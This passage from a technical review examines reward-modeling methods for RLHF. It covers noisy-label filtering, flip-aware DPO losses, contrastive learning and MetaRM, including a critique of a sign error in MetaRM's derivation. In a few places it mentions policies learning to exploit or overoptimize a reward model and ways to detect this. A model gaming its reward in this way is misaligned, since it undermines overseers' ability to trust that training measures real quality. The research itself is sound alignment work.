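Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, cite the Fudan report as an example of the margin approach but choose filtering instead. They train a reward model on HH-RLHF, use it to compute the absolute score gap for every pair, and train a new reward model without the pairs that have the smallest gaps. Keeping 60% of the data worked best for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 89.8% of the time, compared with 80.1% using all the data and 80.5% using the best random subset. For Mistral 7B, keeping half the data raised the rate from 64.3% to 75.0%.

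These results come from the best of several filtering levels for each model, so they somewhat overstate the benefit, but a ten-point gain on 512 test prompts is well beyond sampling error. Performance fell when the researchers kept less than about half of the data. They think the remaining pairs were too uniform. The drop resembles the Fudan result that training on the strongest tenth alone doesn't produce the best model.

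Oddly, Lin and colleagues ignore the sign of the gap. With a gap of −5.86, the studying question would count as one of the most valuable pairs in the dataset and keep its wrong label. Their mathematical argument for large gaps assumes that the labeled response has at least a 50% chance of being the better one, which is false for a pair like this. The filter probably works anyway because most large gaps are positive. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the human labels in the fifth of the data with the largest gaps, and with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest.

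### Estimating flips during training

Two later methods need no separate reward model because they build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs. DPO implicitly scores a response by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference model.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a flip probability ε for each pair while the language model trains. A small logistic regression computes ε from the responses' lengths, their probabilities and their implied scores. The loss is

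−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

This formula averages two probabilities inside one logarithm, whereas smoothing averages two losses. A doubtful label therefore doesn't cap the model's confidence. When ε is below one half, the loss is still lowest at p = 1, but the pair has less effect on training. At one half the pair has no effect, and above that training pushes p toward 0. The paper addresses the same problem as the Fudan report but doesn't cite it.

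The researchers flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result. Their method picked the better response 78.9% of the time, against 65.0% for ordinary DPO. This test favors the method because the researchers chose which labels to flip using a logistic formula similar to the method's own. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow length or probability so closely. With no added flips, the method made a smaller model, Pythia 1B, about five points more accurate than DPO did, but the win rates of its answers were nearly the same (66.9% against 67.0% for DPO).

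*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, much the same three groups as in the Fudan report, but uses weights that change throughout training. It subtracts the running average over recent pairs from a pair's current implied score gap, then divides by the running standard deviation. A high result shifts weight to the ordinary loss, a low result to the reversed loss, and a result near zero to a loss that shrinks the gap. Training starts with plain DPO because the early gaps carry little information.

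Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method's answers beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The results vary a lot. On HH-RLHF prompts, the win rate was 65.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but only 45.8% for the 1.5-billion version.

Subtracting the average also means that once most gaps are well above zero, a pair with a small positive gap falls below the average and counts as evidence of a flipped label, even though the model's scores agree with the label. Because the labels are checked with the same model that is learning from them, an early mistake could reinforce itself. The Fudan method at least scores the labels with its ensemble before the new model starts training.

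### Asking people how strong the preference is

Afsharrad and colleagues object more generally to margins and soft labels because someone has to choose the numbers by hand, without a theory of how people rate responses. Their alternative needs data in which annotators rated the strength of each preference, such as HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which use seven levels. Thresholds divide the range of possible score gaps between two responses into one interval per rating. Training adjusts the reward model's scores and the thresholds together to make the annotator's rating more probable.

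The main version of this method had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark. A Llama 2-style margin came first in one combination, but it beat soft labels in 8 of the 12. The margin's advantage over soft labels is consistent with the Fudan results, because the soft labels here ranged from 0.65 to 0.95 and so could not reverse a wrong label.

With Llama 3.1 8B and HelpSteer2, the method also made 282 errors on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 433 for the ordinary loss. The average score gap on those errors fell by 87%, but this figure is less informative because gaps from models with different score scales aren't comparable. The method penalizes large thresholds, which probably keeps all its scores on a smaller scale.

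## Keeping the reward model useful on new text: contrastive learning and MetaRM

Better labels don't help a reward model much with text unlike anything the annotators compared. The Fudan group tried two remedies that need no new labels. Contrastive learning, applied during the reward model's ordinary training, changes how the model represents text. MetaRM retrains the model with the help of unlabeled answers from the current policy.

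### Contrastive learning

A reward model turns each prompt and response into a vector (a list of numbers), and a final linear layer converts it into a score. When Wang and colleagues plotted these vectors in two dimensions, the chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. They concluded that the model was missing subtle differences between answers. But some overlap is expected, since a chosen response only had to be preferred to one alternative.

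Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to versions of the same item and different vectors to different items. The Fudan group tried two existing contrastive learning methods.

SimCSE encodes every text twice. Dropout randomly switches off a small share of the network, 5% here, so the two vectors h_i and h_i′ for text i differ slightly. The loss for that text is

−log [exp(sim(h_i, h_i′)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h_j′)/τ)],

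where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum covers every text in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar texts from dissimilar ones. The loss falls as the two versions of a text move closer together and away from the other texts.

SwAV also makes two versions of each text but compares them through clusters. It learns a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and assigns each version to them. The network then learns to predict the first version's assignment from the second version's vector, and vice versa. This avoids comparing every text with every other.

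The group applied each method either to the vectors of single responses or to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' vectors. They added the result to the ordinary preference loss:

total loss = preference loss + β · contrastive loss.

For SimCSE, β was 1. For SwAV it was 0.1 with 50 prototypes on responses, and 0.5 with 20 prototypes on differences.

Rewards rose more steadily during PPO with the contrastive reward models than with the baseline, even without a KL penalty. The final policies were only slightly better, and SimCSE on single responses did best overall. The contrastive models were trained with a batch size of 16, while the other reward models used 32, which could account for part of the small difference.

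SimCSE may have worked better on responses than on differences because it conflicts less with the preference loss when applied to single responses. The last layer is linear, so the score gap depends on how far the difference vector points in one particular direction. The preference loss pulls the difference vectors of all pairs towards that direction, while SimCSE pushes them apart. Even on single responses, SimCSE ignores the labels, so it separates two equally good answers just as it separates a good one from a bad one.

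Wang and colleagues present contrastive learning as a way to improve generalization, but they didn't test it on an unfamiliar dataset. All the test prompts came from HH-RLHF and Anthropic's red-teaming records. The only new text the reward models scored was the policy's output, which changed during PPO training.

### MetaRM's four steps

MetaRM deals with the changing policy directly. After a round of PPO, the group collected new answers from the policy and retrained the reward model on the original preference pairs. Each training step has four parts:

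1. Take several of the policy's answers to the same prompt, score them and compute how far apart the scores are.
2. Move the reward model's parameters θ a small step in the direction that spreads these scores, which gives temporary parameters θ′.
3. Compute the ordinary preference loss on a batch of human-labeled pairs, using θ′.
4. Take the gradient of that loss at θ′ and use it to update the original parameters θ.

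The measure of spread for k answers with scores r_1 to r_k is

J = (2/k²) Σ_{i<j} σ(|r_i − r_j|).

With two answers, J is half of σ applied to the gap between their scores. A gap of 0.1 gives J ≈ 0.26 and a gap of 2 gives J ≈ 0.44, with a ceiling of 0.5. The curve is steepest near zero, so step 2 pushes hardest on answers that the model scores almost equally, and those answers may be equally good.

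J also increases as the two answers' scores move apart, regardless of which answer is better. If the reward model scores a false answer 0.1 above a correct one, raising J widens that gap. The information about which answers people prefer still comes only from the old pairs.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a good theoretical reason to want some spread. It proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly the same score, however accurately it ranks them. It also shows that a reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another, which supports adapting it to the current policy. But under this theory a reward model needs accuracy as well as spread, and J measures only spread.

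### The sign in the derivation

Since the group discards the temporary parameters after each step, it isn't obvious what MetaRM teaches the reward model. Wang and colleagues explain it with a first-order expansion. Let L be the preference loss, let g_L and g_J be the gradients of L and J at θ, and let η be the size of step 2. Then θ′ = θ + η g_J, and for small η

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + η (g_L · g_J).

Training lowers this sum, so it favors a negative dot product. Because the gradient g_L points towards higher preference loss, a negative dot product means that spreading the policy's scores also lowers the preference loss, which is a sensible goal.

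The report's explanation has the sign backwards. The report says that the dot product is greater when the direction that lowers the preference loss resembles the direction that raises J, and that the model then learns more from those pairs. The direction that lowers the loss is −g_L, so the dot product is negative when that direction resembles g_J.

Suppose the chosen response in a pair leads by 1 point, so the push towards the human label is 1 − σ(1) ≈ 0.27. The push falls to 0.18 if step 2 widens the lead to 1.5, and rises to 0.38 if step 2 narrows it to 0.5. Leaving aside changes in how the scores respond to the parameters, MetaRM therefore gives more weight to pairs whose lead shrinks in step 2 and less to pairs whose lead grows.

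Dou and colleagues repeat the mistaken explanation in the separate MetaRM paper. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm computes the gradient at θ′ directly. To first order, though, that gradient contains only one of the two terms that come from differentiating the dot product in the expanded sum, so MetaRM minimizes the sum only approximately.

Dou and colleagues scaled the score gaps between answers to a range from 0 to 1. The ordinary reward model's gaps were mostly below 0.2, while MetaRM's were spread more widely. Accuracy on held-out human preferences stayed about the same. The group had no labels for the policy's new answers, so they didn't measure accuracy there, and the wider gaps could reflect either better accuracy on those answers or just greater confidence.

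### Results over successive rounds

The group alternated between MetaRM and PPO for four rounds on dialogue and five on summaries. The figures are wins, ties and losses against the SFT model on 100 prompts.

| Task | Round | GPT-4 | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 1 | 44/44/12 | 48/32/20 |
| | 2 | 65/31/4 | 63/28/9 |
| | 3 | 69/28/3 | 72/22/6 |
| | 4 | 64/31/5 | 68/27/5 |
| Helpfulness | 1 | 39/52/9 | 44/39/17 |
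| | 2 | 62/33/5 | 65/27/8 |
| | 3 | 73/23/4 | 69/29/2 |
| | 4 | 67/27/6 | 65/23/12 |
| Summaries | 1 | 51/11/38 | 54/16/30 |
| | 2 | 55/15/30 | 57/12/31 |
| | 3 | 67/14/19 | 63/15/22 |
| | 4 | 78/5/17 | 77/7/16 |
| | 5 | 72/8/20 | 69/12/19 |

The improvement from the first round to the best one is far too large to be due to chance, but the decline afterwards is less certain. All six win rates fell by 4 to 8 points, and each fall is within sampling error. GPT-4 and the human evaluators probably judged the same answers, so these are closer to three independent results than six. The round after a peak is also lower by definition, and the group ran only one more round after each peak.

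Two other observations make a real decline more likely. On helpfulness, the human evaluators counted 2 losses in round 3 and 12 in round 4, which is harder to explain by chance. In round 4 of the dialogue task, the reward kept rising while perplexity stopped improving steadily, which Dou and colleagues take as a sign that the reward had become less reliable.

### Comparisons with PPO and DPO

For comparisons with other methods, the group used MetaRM's best round on each task.

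| Task | Opponent | GPT-4 | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | PPO | 54/31/15 | 58/24/18 |
| | DPO | 49/16/35 | 53/14/33 |
| Helpfulness | PPO | 65/30/5 | 67/28/5 |
| | DPO | 58/35/7 | 56/34/10 |
| Summaries | PPO | 62/7/31 | 54/19/27 |
| | DPO | 59/6/35 | 66/14/20 |

MetaRM won more often than it lost in every row, and by very large margins on helpfulness. Choosing the best round after seeing the results favors MetaRM somewhat, but not enough to explain 65 wins against 5 losses.

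Extra training might explain more of MetaRM's gains. By round 3, its policy had gone through PPO three times, and the experiments don't include a policy trained with PPO as many times using an unchanged reward model. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of MetaRM from that of further reinforcement learning.

The group also tested MetaRM on prompts from other datasets, using Oasst1 for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. The reward model learned preferences from HH-RLHF but used the policy's answers to the new prompts in step 2. Wang and colleagues report that MetaRM again beat both the SFT model and ordinary PPO, with slightly lower win rates than on familiar prompts. This is the report's only test on unfamiliar datasets. Because the two broad goals stayed the same, it doesn't test how MetaRM handles a change in what people want from an answer.

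### Reusing old labels

MetaRM seems to have had little influence, and no independent test of it appears to have followed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists length control, causal and Bayesian methods, and ensembles as remedies for poor generalization, but not MetaRM, although two names on the survey also appear on the Fudan report. Other papers have still used meta-learning. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* applies it to reward models through two nested levels of optimization, and *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* uses a small meta-learner to link new data generation to policy training.

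The closest later method to MetaRM in its aim doesn't cite it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also retrain the reward model for a changed policy without new labels or samples. They multiply each old pair's loss by

w = [π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected)] / [π_SFT(chosen) · π_SFT(rejected)],

where π is the probability that a model writes the response. Pairs that resemble the current policy's answers count for more. This helps because a reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so it should be most accurate on the text the policy now writes. Unlike J, the weighting keeps the human judgment of which answer is better.

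Judged by a larger reward model instead of humans, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%. A separate single-run experiment included the kind of control that MetaRM's evaluation lacked. PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but PPO with the original reward model reached 67.5% when the researchers only reset the KL penalty's reference point to a more recent policy. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without changing the reward model.

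The weighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair that the new policy was a billion times less likely to write would keep about 98% of its normal weight. The Fudan report mentions a "dynamic KL penalty term" in MetaRM's rounds without explaining it, so a moving reference point may have contributed to MetaRM's results too.

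In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu et al. (2025) reuse existing data in another way. They train classifiers to estimate how well each sample matches the text people prefer, then minimize the worst-case loss over the most relevant samples.

### Inventing labels or collecting new ones

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate preference labels automatically. After each policy update, they pair an answer from the new policy with one from the old policy and label the new one as preferred. They drop pairs where the existing reward model scores the old answer much higher, then retrain the reward model on the rest.

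Unlike J, this gives the reward model a direction. The direction is right only if the update improved the answers, which is doubtful when the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated rounds of DPO. On Arena-Hard it reached 38.4% against 34.7%, with answers about a fifth longer.

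Fresh labels avoid that assumption but don't fully remove the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled new answers from a much smaller policy. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Training on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was safest, because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

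MetaRM's results also leveled off after three or four rounds, so leveling off doesn't by itself show that a lack of new labels hurt it. There is still a theoretical reason to collect them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an error bound with a term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's answers, and preference data closer to those answers can reduce that term. The paper doesn't give a rule for how many labels to buy.

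### Filtering features and detecting outliers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to SimCSE, which keeps the vectors of different texts apart regardless of how the texts differ. Its method, InfoRM, compresses each text into an internal vector that is meant to keep only the information that predicts human preferences. Features such as length should then have less influence on the score, unless they help predict the labels. Length would still affect the score if annotators consistently favored longer answers.

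The researchers also found that answers exploiting the reward model tend to lie far from the SFT model's answers in this compressed space. They observed this pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify the exploitative answers. During reinforcement learning, they penalize this distance instead of applying the usual limit on how far the policy's word probabilities can move.

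Developers can also stop training when a statistical test flags a growing share of answers as outliers, a warning sign that MetaRM doesn't provide. But an outlier is only an unusual answer, so a policy that has found a much better way to respond could trigger the same warning.
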